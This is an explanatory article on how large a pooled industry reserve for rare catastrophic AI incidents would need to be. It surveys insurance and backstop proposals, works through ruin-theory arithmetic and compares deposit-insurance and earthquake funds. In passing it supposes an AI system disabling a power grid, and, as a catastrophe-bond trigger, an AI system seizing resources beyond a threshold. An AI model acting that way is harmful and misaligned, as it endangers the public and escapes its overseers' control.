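# Sizing a pooled reserve for rare catastrophic AI incidents

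## What is a pooled reserve for AI catastrophes, and who has proposed one?

A pooled reserve is a fund that several companies pay into in advance to compensate people harmed by any one of them. US banks have paid into one since the 1930s, and it repays depositors when a bank fails. An AI version would collect money from the companies that build the most capable AI models and compensate victims of a rare, very costly incident, such as a cyberattack in which an AI system disables a power grid. No such fund exists for AI as of December 2026, although lawyers, insurers and policy researchers have proposed several arrangements that resemble one. Whoever sets one up will have to choose its size without knowing how often such incidents will happen or what one will cost.

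Members of a pooled reserve carry the risk together, and money they do not need for claims stays in the fund. In ordinary insurance, the insurer carries the risk. Customers pay premiums, and the insurer covers their losses up to a limit stated in the contract. Insurers can set a price because they have records of many earlier claims, and because claims mostly arrive separately, so premiums from many customers cover the losses of a few.

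A company can also save for its own disasters, often through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored the idea, according to Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But a captive adds no outside money, and Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that a large enough catastrophe would probably leave any AI developer judgment-proof, meaning it would owe more in damages than it could pay.

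In a government bailout, taxpayers pay after the event, and the industry may have contributed nothing. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that no government can credibly promise not to help disaster victims, so the public already carries part of the risk. A pooled reserve would move some of that cost to the companies that create the risk.

### The basic terms

A small example introduces most of the terms. Suppose 100 farmers each own a wooden barn, fire destroys one barn every five years on average, and a new barn costs $50,000. The farmers agree to contribute to a common fund that pays to rebuild any member's barn. A fire that triggers a payment is a *covered event*. The *frequency* of covered events, written λ (lambda), is the average number per year, here 0.2. The *recurrence interval* is the average time between them, here five years, and equals 1/λ when the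 frequency is constant. *Severity* is the cost of one event, here $50,000. Frequency times average severity gives the expected annual loss, $10,000, or $100 per farmer. Each farmer's regular payment is the *levy*, and it is a *fair levy* when the total collected each year equals the expected annual loss.

Even with a fair levy, the fund may not have enough money when a fire happens. If a barn burns down at the end of the third year, the fund holds $30,000 and owes $50,000. A fund that owes more than it holds has reached *exhaustion*. The farmers could reduce this risk by building up a larger balance, say $100,000, which would pay for two fires in quick succession. The balance they aim for, chosen so that exhaustion is acceptably unlikely, is the *target size*. Alternatively, they could agree that after a fire every member pays a share of any shortfall, in this case $200 each. Insurers call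 this a *retrospective premium*.

The farmers might also split the cost of a fire into *layers*, bands of loss paid by different parties. The owner of the burnt barn pays the first $5,000, the fund pays from there up to $50,000, and the county government promises to pay anything above that, a promise called a *backstop*. The owner's layer cuts the fair levy to $90 and gives the owner a reason to be careful. A farmer who knows that others will pay for a new barn may grow careless with lamps, a tendency economists call *moral hazard*.

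Several things change the sum over time. If the farmers build another 100 barns, they double their *exposure*, the amount of risky activity, and should expect twice as many fires. For AI, exposure might be the number of models in service multiplied by the years they run, or the amount of text they process. As timber and wages get more expensive, the same fire costs more each year. This *claims inflation* can outpace consumer prices. The fund's *real return* is what it earns on its savings after subtracting claims inflation. A smouldering bale that someone puts out in time is a *near miss*, or precursor. It costs the fund nothing, but it is evidence about how often barns catch fire.

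The most important term for AI is *heavy tail*, a pattern in which the few largest events account for most of the total cost. Suppose that one fire in 100 spreads to all 100 barns and destroys them. It costs $5 million, slightly more than the other 99 fires combined. Average severity rises from $50,000 to $99,500, and the fair levy from $100 to $199. A fire like this happens only about once in 500 years, so the farmers may well have set the levy at $100 without anyone in the valley having seen one.

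Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of business deployments, so a defect in one model could affect thousands of firms at once. The study's 37 authors come from insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers, among others. They use "catastrophic" as insurers do, for losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They class losses above $50 billion as "societal-scale" and consider them nearly uninsurable on private markets.

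### How much insurance AI developers can buy

The proposals for a pool respond to a shortage of ordinary insurance. OpenAI has bought up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that Allen cites in the CSIS study. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Specialist insurers cover AI risks only up to $25 million to $50 million per customer. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story by Jean Eaglesham that Hindustan Times also ran as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

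Specialist AI insurers told Eaglesham that the largest developers are accumulating potential liabilities of tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars. These insurers profit when developers worry, so the estimate deserves some caution. The lack of cover is harder to dispute. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told her that the big developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody sells it.

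Anthropic has told investors much the same. In the registration statement for its planned share sale, quoted by the National Law Review, the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity or expertise of any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." Companies write such disclosures pessimistically because shareholders can sue over risks they omit, but here insurers give a similar account.

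Meanwhile, many insurers are gaining the right to exclude AI from policies that other businesses already hold. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. It is considering more for AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision. More than 60 insurers have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests, according to Allen's figures. The broadest wording, from the insurer W. R. Berkley, removes cover for any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could void the cover. Many of these insurers have not used their exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

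The exclusions mostly affect firms that use AI, so they affect a developers' fund indirectly. If a hospital or bank has no insurance for the AI system it runs, a person the system injures has fewer solvent parties to claim from. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys the market more widely and identifies four responses from insurers: excluding AI, adding special clauses, covering it expressly, or not mentioning AI in their policies.

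The gap is widest for a single failure that hits many firms at once. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. Several products cover false output from a chatbot, but none covers the accumulated losses if a major provider's model failed and its customers all filed claims together. Insurance relies on most policyholders being unharmed when a few are harmed, and such a failure would harm many of them at the same time.

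Some experts think the shortage will pass. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would turn out "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should develop, as one did for cyberattacks. Allen answers that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Trout and colleagues expect cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate, and think a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions could strain private markets but that they would survive. If they are right, a pool or government promise would be needed in the long run only for losses above that level, and for smaller losses only until the private market can cover them.

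### Proposals for sharing the cost

The closest thing to a pooled reserve is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes one for frontier AI companies, the few that train the most capable models. The companies would insure each other against catastrophe on a not-for-profit basis, with help from conventional insurers, much as American nuclear operators do through their own mutual. The mutual would also enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Trout and colleagues describe its finances in more detail in their longer study. The case for the mutual rests largely on incentives. A company that must help pay for a rival's disaster has a reason to inspect the rival's safety work, and members who share a research budget cannot each wait for the others to fund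 it.

The three people who wrote the mutual proposal all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain from a market built on their plan. Trout disclosed his position there in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) and said he had finished the essay's research before he joined.

Firms in one industry that use similar AI systems could form a pool like the protection and indemnity clubs, the mutuals that shipowners have run since 1855. The members could set safety practices for each other and pay the people whom their systems harm. Such clubs would spread the risk among the users of AI, whereas a developers' mutual places it with the companies that build the models. The concentration that Leung and colleagues describe is a weakness for these clubs, because if every hospital in a club relies on the same model,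 the members may all need the money in the same week.

Other authors would have a government cover losses beyond what the industry can pay. Allen asks Congress to prepare a backstop modeled on the American nuclear liability system. Each company would cover the lowest layer of its own losses, the industry would jointly cover the next layer through retrospective premiums, and the federal government would cover losses above both. He wants Congress to have the scheme ready but not put it into effect until a national database of AI incidents has enough loss data to calibrate it. He also wants the law to define in advance what counts as a catastrophic AI event, citing the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, after which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until January 2024 over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion in claims. Alongside the backstop, he recommends licensing independent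 AI auditors under a scheme developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that funded his study.

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes a similar stack of compulsory private insurance, a shared industry pool and federal reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The main objection to any such scheme concerns the federal layer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave companies with the profits and the public with the losses. Trout and colleagues see evidence of moral hazard in the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they describe as a plain subsidy. They and Allen prefer the nuclear insurance model because the industry's own money covers losses first.

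Friedman proposes shared residual liability instead of a standing fund. When one frontier company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the others must cover the rest in proportion to how risky each of them is. State guaranty associations in the United States already work this way when an insurer goes bankrupt. To limit moral hazard, the obligation would normally begin only once the company at fault had paid all it could. Friedman also considers earlier triggers, since bankrupting a developer might interrupt its safety work or hand its technology to a worse owner. With an earlier trigger, he suggests treating the other companies' payments as loans that the company at fault must repay. The plan ties up no money in advance, but it works only if the surviving companies can pay when a catastrophe happens.

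Trout's 2024 proposal would collect money in advance, but it is aimed mainly at changing behaviour. Every developer above a certain scale of computing power would pay the government a fee for each training run, the process that produces a new model. In return, the government would take on the cost of disasters that no private insurer could cover. The fee would be based on risk estimates from experts, including the developers. Trout recommends spending the revenue on public programmes related to AI, above all on safety research. That may well make disasters less likely, but the government would have to find other money to compensate victims.

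In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers raise the money from capital markets by issuing catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors hand over the full sum at the start, and a separate legal entity holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a catastrophe meets the bond's conditions, the money goes to compensation and the investors lose it. The money is therefore certain to exist, which a retrospective premium cannot guarantee. The conditions that trigger payment are difficult to write, however. A court ruling would be accurate but slow, while a measurable event, such as an AI system seizing resources beyond some threshold, would release money quickly but might not match the actual harm. Leung and colleagues think the lack of an accepted trigger explains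 why no such bonds have appeared for failures of a major AI model. They expect mutual pools to form before bonds, and a government backstop to come last.

China has begun building a related kind of reserve. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines calling for a national risk-reserve system to support specialised insurance in priority technologies, including AI, with pilot zones around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. Allen describes its stated purpose as speeding up the adoption of new technology. The reserve would back insurers, so it serves a different need from a fund that developers build up for the people they might harm.

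| Proposal | Who pays | When | For what | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual (Trout and colleagues) | Frontier developers, as owners | In advance, through premiums | Members' catastrophic losses | Illustrative only |
| Layered federal backstop (CSIS) | Each company, then the industry, then the government | Industry share after the event | Defined catastrophic AI events | About $500 million, then low tens of billions, then federal money |
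| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | The other frontier developers | After the event | Damages that the company at fault cannot pay | None |
| Government indemnity (Trout, 2024) | Developers pay fees, the government pays losses | Fee at each training run | Disasters that private insurers cannot cover | None |
| Catastrophe bonds (AI Frontiers) | Investors, in return for yearly payments from developers | Full sum in advance | Events that meet the bond's conditions | $350–500 million, later $3–5 billion |

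None of the sums in the table comes from an estimate of how often covered events will happen and what they will cost. Allen credits the figures in the layered plan to Trout and colleagues, who call the proportions in their diagram illustrative and leave a full treatment to a later paper. The figures are close to the layers of the American nuclear system, which Trout and colleagues put at about $500 million from insurers and about $13 billion from the industry. Allen thinks the exact figures matter less than the principle that industry money should be used before public money.

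Reti and Weil do show their arithmetic, but they start from what developers might be willing to spend. They suppose that five companies each pay $10 million a year. They assume that investors will lose an average of 2% of their money a year, equivalent to one total loss every 50 years, and will demand an additional four to six times that amount as compensation for the uncertainty. The yearly payment is then 10% to 14% of the bond, so the companies' combined $50 million supports a bond of about $350 million to $500 million. A $500 million bond would cover 0.5% of the roughly $100 billion in direct losses in Trout and colleagues' illustrative disaster.

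## How large must a fund be if the odds and costs are known?

None of these proposals starts from the odds and cost of a disaster, because nobody knows them well. If they were known, the calculation would be fairly simple, and it would show that a fund can collect the right amount on average and still be more likely than not to run short when the first disaster comes.

Suppose a covered event costs the fund $20 billion and events happen once in 25 years on average, a frequency λ of 0.04 a year. The fund starts empty, earns nothing on its savings, and faces compensation costs that never rise, although investment returns and inflation would both change the result in practice. These figures are assumptions that make the arithmetic easy, but $20 billion is in the low tens of billions, where Trout and colleagues think private insurance markets would come under strain.

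### Events that arrive at random

Events that happen once in 25 years on average come at irregular intervals. The usual model for their timing is the *Poisson process*, which works like a daily lottery. A drum holds 9,125 balls, one for each day in 25 years, and only one is red. Someone draws a ball every day and puts it back, and drawing the red ball means a disaster. That happens once in 25 years on average, but it could happen tomorrow, twice in a month, or not for a century.

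The chance of getting through one day without a disaster is 9,124/9,125. The chance of getting through 25 years is that fraction multiplied by itself 9,125 times, which is about 0.37. Drawing every minute from a much bigger drum would give almost exactly the same answer. As the draws become more frequent the result settles at 1/e, where e is the constant 2.718 on which natural logarithms are based. For any frequency λ and any number of years t:

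chance of no event = exp(−λt)

chance of at least one event = 1 − exp(−λt)

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x. In the example, the chance of at least one event is 3.9% in one year, 33% in 10 years, 63% in 25 and 86% in 50. *Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, from California's emergency services office, gives 4%, 34%, 64% and 87% for a 25-year flood or earthquake over the same periods. Its figures are slightly higher because the office treats each year as a single draw with a 4% chance.

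More than one event can happen in a period. Over 25 years, the fund has a 37% chance of no event, a 37% chance of exactly one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more.

The model assumes that disasters occur at a constant rate and do not influence each other. Chen (2026) sets out both conditions in *M8 Ruin Models*, a set of lecture notes for actuarial students. Each day is like a draw from a drum that always holds the same balls, so one disaster does not make another less likely. USGS, the American agency that monitors floods, now often gives the yearly chance of a flood instead of its recurrence interval, partly to remind people that the same is true of rare floods. Both conditions are doubtful for AI. More capable systems may cause disasters more often, and a first disaster would probably make developers and governments behave differently.

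### The levy and the balance

The fair levy is the frequency times the severity, or 0.04 × $20 billion = $0.8 billion a year. Over 25 years the fund collects $20 billion and, on average, pays out the same amount.

The balance follows a simple rule. Next year's balance is this year's balance, plus the levy, minus $20 billion for each event during the year. If u is the money the fund starts with, c is the yearly levy, S is the cost of one event and N(t) is the number of events in the first t years, then

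balance after t years = u + ct − S × N(t)

Suppose the first two events come at the end of years 30 and 41. The fund holds $24 billion after 30 years, pays $20 billion for the first event, and keeps $4 billion. Eleven more years of levies bring it to $12.8 billion, which is $7.2 billion less than it needs for the second event. The fund runs out even though the $32.8 billion it collected over 41 years equals the expected cost of events in that time.

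### Why a fair levy usually comes up short

A fund that starts empty and charges a fair levy takes 25 years to save enough for one event. If the first event comes sooner, the fund fails, and the chance of that is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The recurrence interval does not change this figure. If events came once in 50 years, the fair levy would halve to $0.4 billion, the fund would need 50 years to save $20 billion, and the chance of an event in that time would again be 63%. If they came once in 500 years, the levy would be $40 million and the chance would still be 63%. The cost of an event does not change the figure either, because a fair levy always takes one full recurrence interval to save for one event. A rarer disaster therefore lowers members' bills but not the chance that it happens before the fund has saved enough to cover it.

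The chance is well above half, even though the average wait is 25 years, because a few very long waits pull the average up. Half of first events come within 17.3 years, before the fund reaches $13.9 billion.

When the event comes too early for the fund to cover it, it comes after 10.5 years on average. At that point the fund has about $8.4 billion and is $11.6 billion short.

A fund that survives its first event can still be overdrawn later. *Notes on risk theory* (Martin-Löf and Sköllermo, 2011) gives an exact formula for the chance that a fund that starts empty has never been overdrawn by a given date. In this example the chance is 37% after 25 years, 27% after 50, 20% after 100 and 6% after 1,000.

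If the levy only equals expected claims, the fund will eventually run out, however much it starts with, unless events always cost the same and come at perfectly regular intervals. *Ruin probability for renewal risk models with neutral net profit condition* (Grigutis, Karbonskis and Šiaulys, 2023) gives a simplified proof of this long-known theorem. The fund runs out because the typical gap between actual and expected payouts keeps growing, and the levy includes no surplus to cover it. In the example, the standard deviation of total payouts, a measure of that gap, is $20 billion over 25 years and $40 billion over 100.

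### Four ways to lower the chance

Suppose members pay m times the fair levy until the fund holds enough for one event. They then need 1/m of a recurrence interval to save the money, and the chance that an event comes first is

1 − exp(−1/m)

| Multiple of the fair levy (m) | Levy per year | Time to save $20 billion | Chance that an event comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.8 billion | 25 years | 63% |
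| 2 | $1.6 billion | 12.5 years | 39% |
| 5 | $4 billion | 5 years | 18% |
| 9.5 | $7.6 billion | 2.6 years | 10% |
| 19.5 | $15.6 billion | 1.3 years | 5% |
| 99.5 | $79.6 billion | 3 months | 1% |

The formula also gives the levy needed to hold the chance at some level p, which is −1/ln(1 − p) times the fair levy, where ln is the natural logarithm. When p is small, this multiple is close to 1/p, so halving the risk roughly doubles the levy. The 10% row is a lenient standard. Chen gives 99% as an example of the chance of staying solvent that regulators might require of an ordinary insurer over a set period. The last row applies a similar standard, and its levy of almost $80 billion a year for three months amounts to asking for the whole fund at the start.

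Under either levy, members pay $20 billion before the fund can cover its first event, but the high levy collects it in 2.6 years instead of 25. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the likely premiums for compulsory catastrophe insurance as high, though not beyond the means of the major frontier developers. That judgement concerns insurance premiums, and it may well not hold for a levy of $7.6 billion a year. At the $50 million a year that Reti and Weil imagined five developers paying for their catastrophe bond, the fund would need 400 years to save for one event.

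Once the balance reaches $20 billion, the fund can stop collecting until an event empties it, then resume at the high rate. Each refill carries the same 10% chance that the next event comes before the balance is restored. A fund run this way would last about 250 years on average before exhaustion, and its chance of exhaustion in the first 50 years would be about 24%, compared with 73% under a fair levy.

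*Starting capital* can replace a high levy. If the fund opens with $17.9 billion, it needs only 2.6 years of the fair levy to reach $20 billion, and the chance that an event comes before then is again 10%. Opening with the full $20 billion guarantees that the fund can pay for the first event, but leaves a 26% chance that a second event exhausts it within 25 years. The fund would have to open with about $34 billion to bring that chance below 10%.

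This money could come from a government or from catastrophe bonds, which Trout and colleagues note draw on a much larger pool of money than insurers hold. *A Public-Private Insurance Model for Natural Risk Management* (2020) describes a government-backed scheme for earthquakes and floods in Italy. The state tops the fund up when its balance falls below the starting level. Premiums must be high enough to keep both the chance that a year's claims exceed the money available and the chance that the state has to pay in again within set limits. The scheme spreads its risk over homes across a whole country, which one fund for AI disasters cannot do.

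A *payout cap* limits what the fund owes for each event. If members keep paying $0.8 billion a year but the fund promises at most $2.1 billion per event, it can meet that promise after 2.6 years, and the chance of failure at the first event is 10%. This makes the fund much safer for its members, but victims must get the other $17.9 billion from the company at fault or a government backstop. The cap doesn't reduce the chance of failure if the levy falls in proportion. The fair levy for a $2.1 billion cap is about $84 million a year, and at that levy the chance of failure is back at 63%.

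Borrowing lets the fund pay victims first and collect from members afterwards. In this simple model, which leaves out interest, a credit line has the same effect as starting capital of the same size, so a $17.9 billion line brings the chance of failure at the first event to 10%. But the fund must then repay the debt while it should be saving for the next event. Repaying the average shortfall of $11.6 billion would take 14.5 years of the fair levy, and the chance of another event in that time is 44%. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) studies a broad class of models in which a balance may stay below zero for a while.

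Finding a lender is harder than the calculation implies. Jaffee and Russell (1996), in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, argue that private catastrophe insurance fails mainly because insurers cannot raise enough capital to cover a large loss. They give less weight to the difficulty of estimating the risk and the carelessness that insurance can encourage. A fund that plans to borrow $18 billion just after an AI disaster would have the same problem, probably when lenders are nervous about the whole industry.

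| Remedy | What a 10% chance of failure at the first event requires | Who carries the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher early levy | $7.6 billion a year for 2.6 years | Members in the first years |
| Starting capital | $17.9 billion on the first day, then the fair levy | Investors, the state or founding members |
| Payout cap | At most $2.1 billion per event, with the levy kept at $0.8 billion | Victims, the company at fault or a backstop |
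| Borrowing | A credit line of $17.9 billion | Later members, who repay the loan |

Every row uses the same 2.6 years because the first event has a 10% chance of coming within that time. To keep the chance of a shortfall at 10%, the fund must by then be able to pay everything it has promised. The remedies can be combined. Starting with $10 billion cuts the levy needed from $7.6 billion to $3.8 billion a year, and also capping payouts at $15 billion would cut it to $1.9 billion.

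### Ruin theory

Actuaries study this problem in *ruin theory*. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg set out the basic model in 1903, and the mathematician Harald Cramér developed it from the 1930s. It describes an insurer that starts with some capital, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims that arrive as a Poisson process. Ruin occurs when the insurer's balance falls below zero, which for a pooled reserve means the money has run out. The balance formula above is the Lundberg–Cramér model with every claim set to $20 billion.

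Ruin theory extends the calculation beyond the first event. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo show that if an insurer starts with nothing and collects m times the expected claims for ever, the chance it is ever ruined is exactly 1/m, whatever the frequency of claims and however their sizes vary around the average. At twice the fair levy that chance is 50%, compared with 39% for ruin at the first event. At 9.5 times the fair levy it is 10.5%, compared with 10%, so nearly all the risk at that levy is that the first event comes too soon. The formula assumes that members never stop paying, but they would surely want some money back after 25 years at $7.6 billion a year, when they would have paid $190 billion to insure against one expected event of $20 billion.

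For an insurer that starts with capital u, Lundberg found an upper limit on the chance of ruin:

chance of ever being ruined ≤ exp(−Ru)

The adjustment coefficient, R, measures how quickly the chance of ever exhausting the fund falls as starting capital rises. When every claim costs the same amount S, R is the positive solution of exp(RS) = 1 + mRS. In the example, the levy is twice the fair rate (m = 2), so RS is about 1.26. The fund would need at most $37 billion of starting capital to keep the chance of exhaustion below 10%.

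The equation for R does not include the claim frequency λ, so an AI fund can need far more capital than an ordinary insurer with the same income and expected costs. Suppose a car insurer expects to pay 1,000 claims a year of $800,000 each, or $0.8 billion in total, the same as the AI fund. If it also charges twice that amount, Lundberg's limit shows that less than $1.5 million of capital is enough to keep its chance of ruin below 10%. The AI fund needs up to 25,000 times as much, because the capital required grows with the size of one claim and the fund's claims are 25,000 times larger.

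Much of the theory's practical value depends on having many claims. With 1,000 claims a year, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 3% of the average. An AI fund in the example averages 0.4 events a decade, and the standard deviation of its ten-year total is 158% of the average. The American Academy of Actuaries (2001) makes the same distinction between ordinary property claims, which are mostly predictable and independent, and catastrophes, which are infrequent and cause many related claims at once. The shortcuts that actuaries use for large portfolios, such as assuming that total claims follow a bell curve, are of little use for a fund that may have one claim in a generation.

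The theory also works best over unlimited time. Chen explains that the chance of ever being ruined is easier to calculate than the chance of ruin by a certain date, and is an upper limit on that chance. This approximation is convenient for an established insurer with capital, but a fund that starts with nothing faces most of its risk in the first few years, which are the years that members and victims will care about.

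Uneven costs cause more trouble. Lundberg's limit holds only when very large claims are rare enough for R to exist. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) explains that the classical theory no longer applies to heavy-tailed claims, because the average that defines R becomes infinite. A different formula takes over. Charles University's *Summary of 1. risk theory* gives it for large u, and it amounts to this:

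chance of ever being ruined ≈ (share of expected losses in the layer above u) ÷ (m − 1)

*Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) describes the difference behind the two formulas. Ruin usually comes from many small losses building up, but when losses have a heavy tail, it comes from a single enormous loss.

A fund can need far more capital when the cost of events varies. Suppose that events still cost $20 billion on average and still come once in 25 years, but the cheapest costs $6.7 billion. For any cost above that, 35% of the events that reach it also reach twice that cost. Four events in five then cost less than the $20 billion in the original example. But with twice the fair levy, the starting capital needed to keep the chance of exhaustion below 10% rises from at most $37 billion to nearly $300 billion.

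Chen lists some simplifications in the standard model. The model leaves out the cost of running the fund, so the actual levy would be higher. It also assumes the insurer pays every claim on the day of the loss, which makes the example too pessimistic, since claims from a real disaster can take years to settle. Merck and its insurers took more than six years to resolve the NotPetya dispute, and a fund collecting $0.8 billion a year would raise another $5 billion in that time.

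The largest simplification is treating λ as known. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo justify this for ordinary insurance because such risks change slowly, so past losses are a fair guide to future ones. There are no past losses from AI catastrophes from which to estimate λ, and an error in λ directly affects the result. If events actually come once in 10 years on average, a levy of $7.6 billion is only 3.8 times the fair levy, and the chance that the first event comes before the fund can cover it is 23%.

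## How do existing funds decide how much is enough?

Funds that pay for bank failures and earthquakes have also had to choose a target size without knowing the true frequency of the disasters they cover. They use three kinds of rule. A *simulation rule* simulates past losses to find the balance that would have covered them. A *probability rule* sets the largest acceptable chance of running out of money and calculates the balance needed to stay within it. A *share rule* sets the target as a fixed percentage of whatever the fund covers.

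### Replaying sixty years of bank failures

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, used a simulation to size its fund. The agency tracks the fund's *reserve ratio*, which is its balance divided by all insured deposits. In June 2025 the fund held $145.3 billion, or 1.36% of insured deposits, according to *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026*, a memo to the agency's board (Felton 2025).

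The FDIC ran the simulation after its fund had gone into deficit twice in 20 years. In *Toward a Long-Term Strategy for Deposit Insurance Fund Management*, the FDIC (2010) blames the deficits on levies that fell in good years and rose in bad ones. Banks at first paid 8.33 cents a year on every $100 of domestic deposits. Few banks failed, and bankers soon wanted to pay less. In 1940 one banker argued that the fund, then $496 million, could meet demands "even of crisis proportions". From 1950 Congress refunded banks enough to cut the levy roughly in half. More than 1,600 insured institutions then failed between 1980 and 1994, and in 1991 the fund owed $6.9 billion more than it held.

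Something similar happened after the fund recovered. A 1996 law stopped the FDIC from charging sound banks once the ratio reached 1.25%, so more than 90% of the industry paid nothing for a decade. By the end of 2009 the fund was $20.9 billion in deficit, and that year's levies came to more than 140% of the industry's net income.

The FDIC calculated the constant levy rate that would have kept its fund from falling below zero between 1950 and 2010. It used the actual losses and volume of deposits for each year and assumed that the fund was invested in US Treasury securities. It then adjusted the rate until the fund's lowest point, in 2009, was exactly zero. It repeated the calculation under different policies for returning money to banks.

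| Policy for returning money | Levy needed, per $100 of deposits | Peak ratio before the 1980s crisis | Peak ratio before the 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return nothing | 7.44 cents | 2.48% | 2.03% |
| Return everything above a 1.5% ratio | 21.96 cents | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| Return part of the excess above 2%, and more above 2.5% | 8.45 cents | 2.24% | 1.98% |
| Cut the levy by a quarter at 2%, by half at 2.5% | 8.47 cents | 2.31% | 2.01% |

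A fund capped at 1.5% can survive, but only because banks pay nearly three times as much whenever the balance is below the cap, including in the crisis years. The other policies all need a ratio of about 2% or more before each crisis. The FDIC preferred to cut the levy in steps because that kept payments steadiest, and in December 2010 its board adopted 2% as the long-run target. Congress had meanwhile changed the levy's base from deposits to assets minus equity. On that larger base, the same policy needs a levy of 5.29 cents per $100.

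The simulation left no margin, since the FDIC chose the levy rate that brought the fund to exactly zero. It also left out the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, whose costs fell on a separate insurer, and the agency acknowledged that including them would require a much higher ratio. Even without those costs, the simulated fund needed more than 2% before the 1980s banking crisis, so a fund that stopped growing at 2% would probably have run out at the same levy rate. Felton's memo therefore treats 2% as a minimum goal, not a cap. By law, the target must be at least 1.35% and has no upper limit.

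Banks think the target may be too high. Two economists at the American Bankers Association, whose members pay the levy, make the case in *Is the FDIC's 2% Designated Reserve Ratio still the right target?* (Mitchell and Kleinpaste, 2026). Their main argument is that the 2010 simulation had to rely on expected losses, because the fund records a loss when it expects a bank to fail. From early 2008 to early 2010 the FDIC set aside about $102.6 billion, but the banks that failed from 2008 to 2013 eventually cost it about $69 billion. They also argue that banks now hold more capital than in the 1980s. They ask the FDIC to rerun the simulation with final losses, but do not propose a different target.

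The criticism is fair as far as final losses go. But a fund has to look solvent during a crisis, when nobody knows what those losses will be, and Mitchell and Kleinpaste accept that final losses could understate the danger at that point. An AI fund would have the same difficulty for longer, because courts might take years to decide what a disaster cost.

The fund's ratio has never reached 2%. It was 1.11% after three large regional banks failed in spring 2023, and 1.50% in the third quarter of 2026 (Foster, 2026, *FDIC says insured banks earned $84.8 billion in the third quarter*). Mitchell and Kleinpaste report that the FDIC projects a ratio of 2% by the end of 2031, but its projections do not allow for the lower levies it proposed in June 2026. The Kansas City Fed describes that proposal as a cut of 2 cents per $100 in the starting rates for small banks, now that the ratio is above the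 legal minimum. The 2010 simulation kept rates unchanged until the ratio reached 2%.

### Setting a chance of failure

Solvency II, the European Union's insurance law, requires each insurer to hold enough capital to have at least a 99.5% chance of meeting its obligations over the next 12 months. Insurers call this a 1-in-200-year standard, because an insurer that only just met it every year would fail about once in 200 years.

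The California Earthquake Authority, which sells earthquake insurance to the state's households, is stricter. It aims to have enough money to pay all claims in all but about one year in 350, which leaves a 0.29% chance of falling short in a given year. If it did fall short, it would pay each household the same percentage of what it was owed. For 2026 its board also set an upper limit, at the 1-in-500-year level, according to Reinsurance News.

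The Authority could pay $19.7 billion in claims at the end of 2025. Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds supplied $7.9 billion of that, or about 40% (Musselwhite, 2026, *CEA’s risk transfer reaches $8.2bn driven by increase in traditional reinsurance*). An AI fund could also count such cover towards its target if it could find sellers, but it would have to keep renewing the cover, as the Authority does.

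A stricter percentage can be expensive when the cost of events varies. In the heavy-tailed version of the running example, events still cost $20 billion on average, but a few cost far more. A 1-in-200-year standard over one year then requires about $27 billion, the Authority's 1-in-350 minimum about $39 billion, and its 1-in-500 upper limit about $50 billion.

### The horizon matters as much as the percentage

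A probability rule needs a period as well as a percentage. In the simple version of the running example, a $20 billion event happens once every 25 years on average. The chance of no event in a year is 96.1%, below the 99.5% that Solvency II requires. The chance of no more than one is 99.9%, so a fund holding $20 billion meets the standard.

The expected number of events over ten years is 0.4. The chance of no more than one event is 93.8%, and of no more than two is 99.2%, which just misses the standard, so the fund must be able to pay for three events, or $60 billion. At the fair levy, members would pay in $8 billion over the decade, but events can come early, so the fund would still have to start with about $53 billion.

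The same calculation for other periods and percentages gives the following targets, before counting levies:

| Period | 90% chance of lasting | 95% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0 | $0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 10 years | $20 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion |
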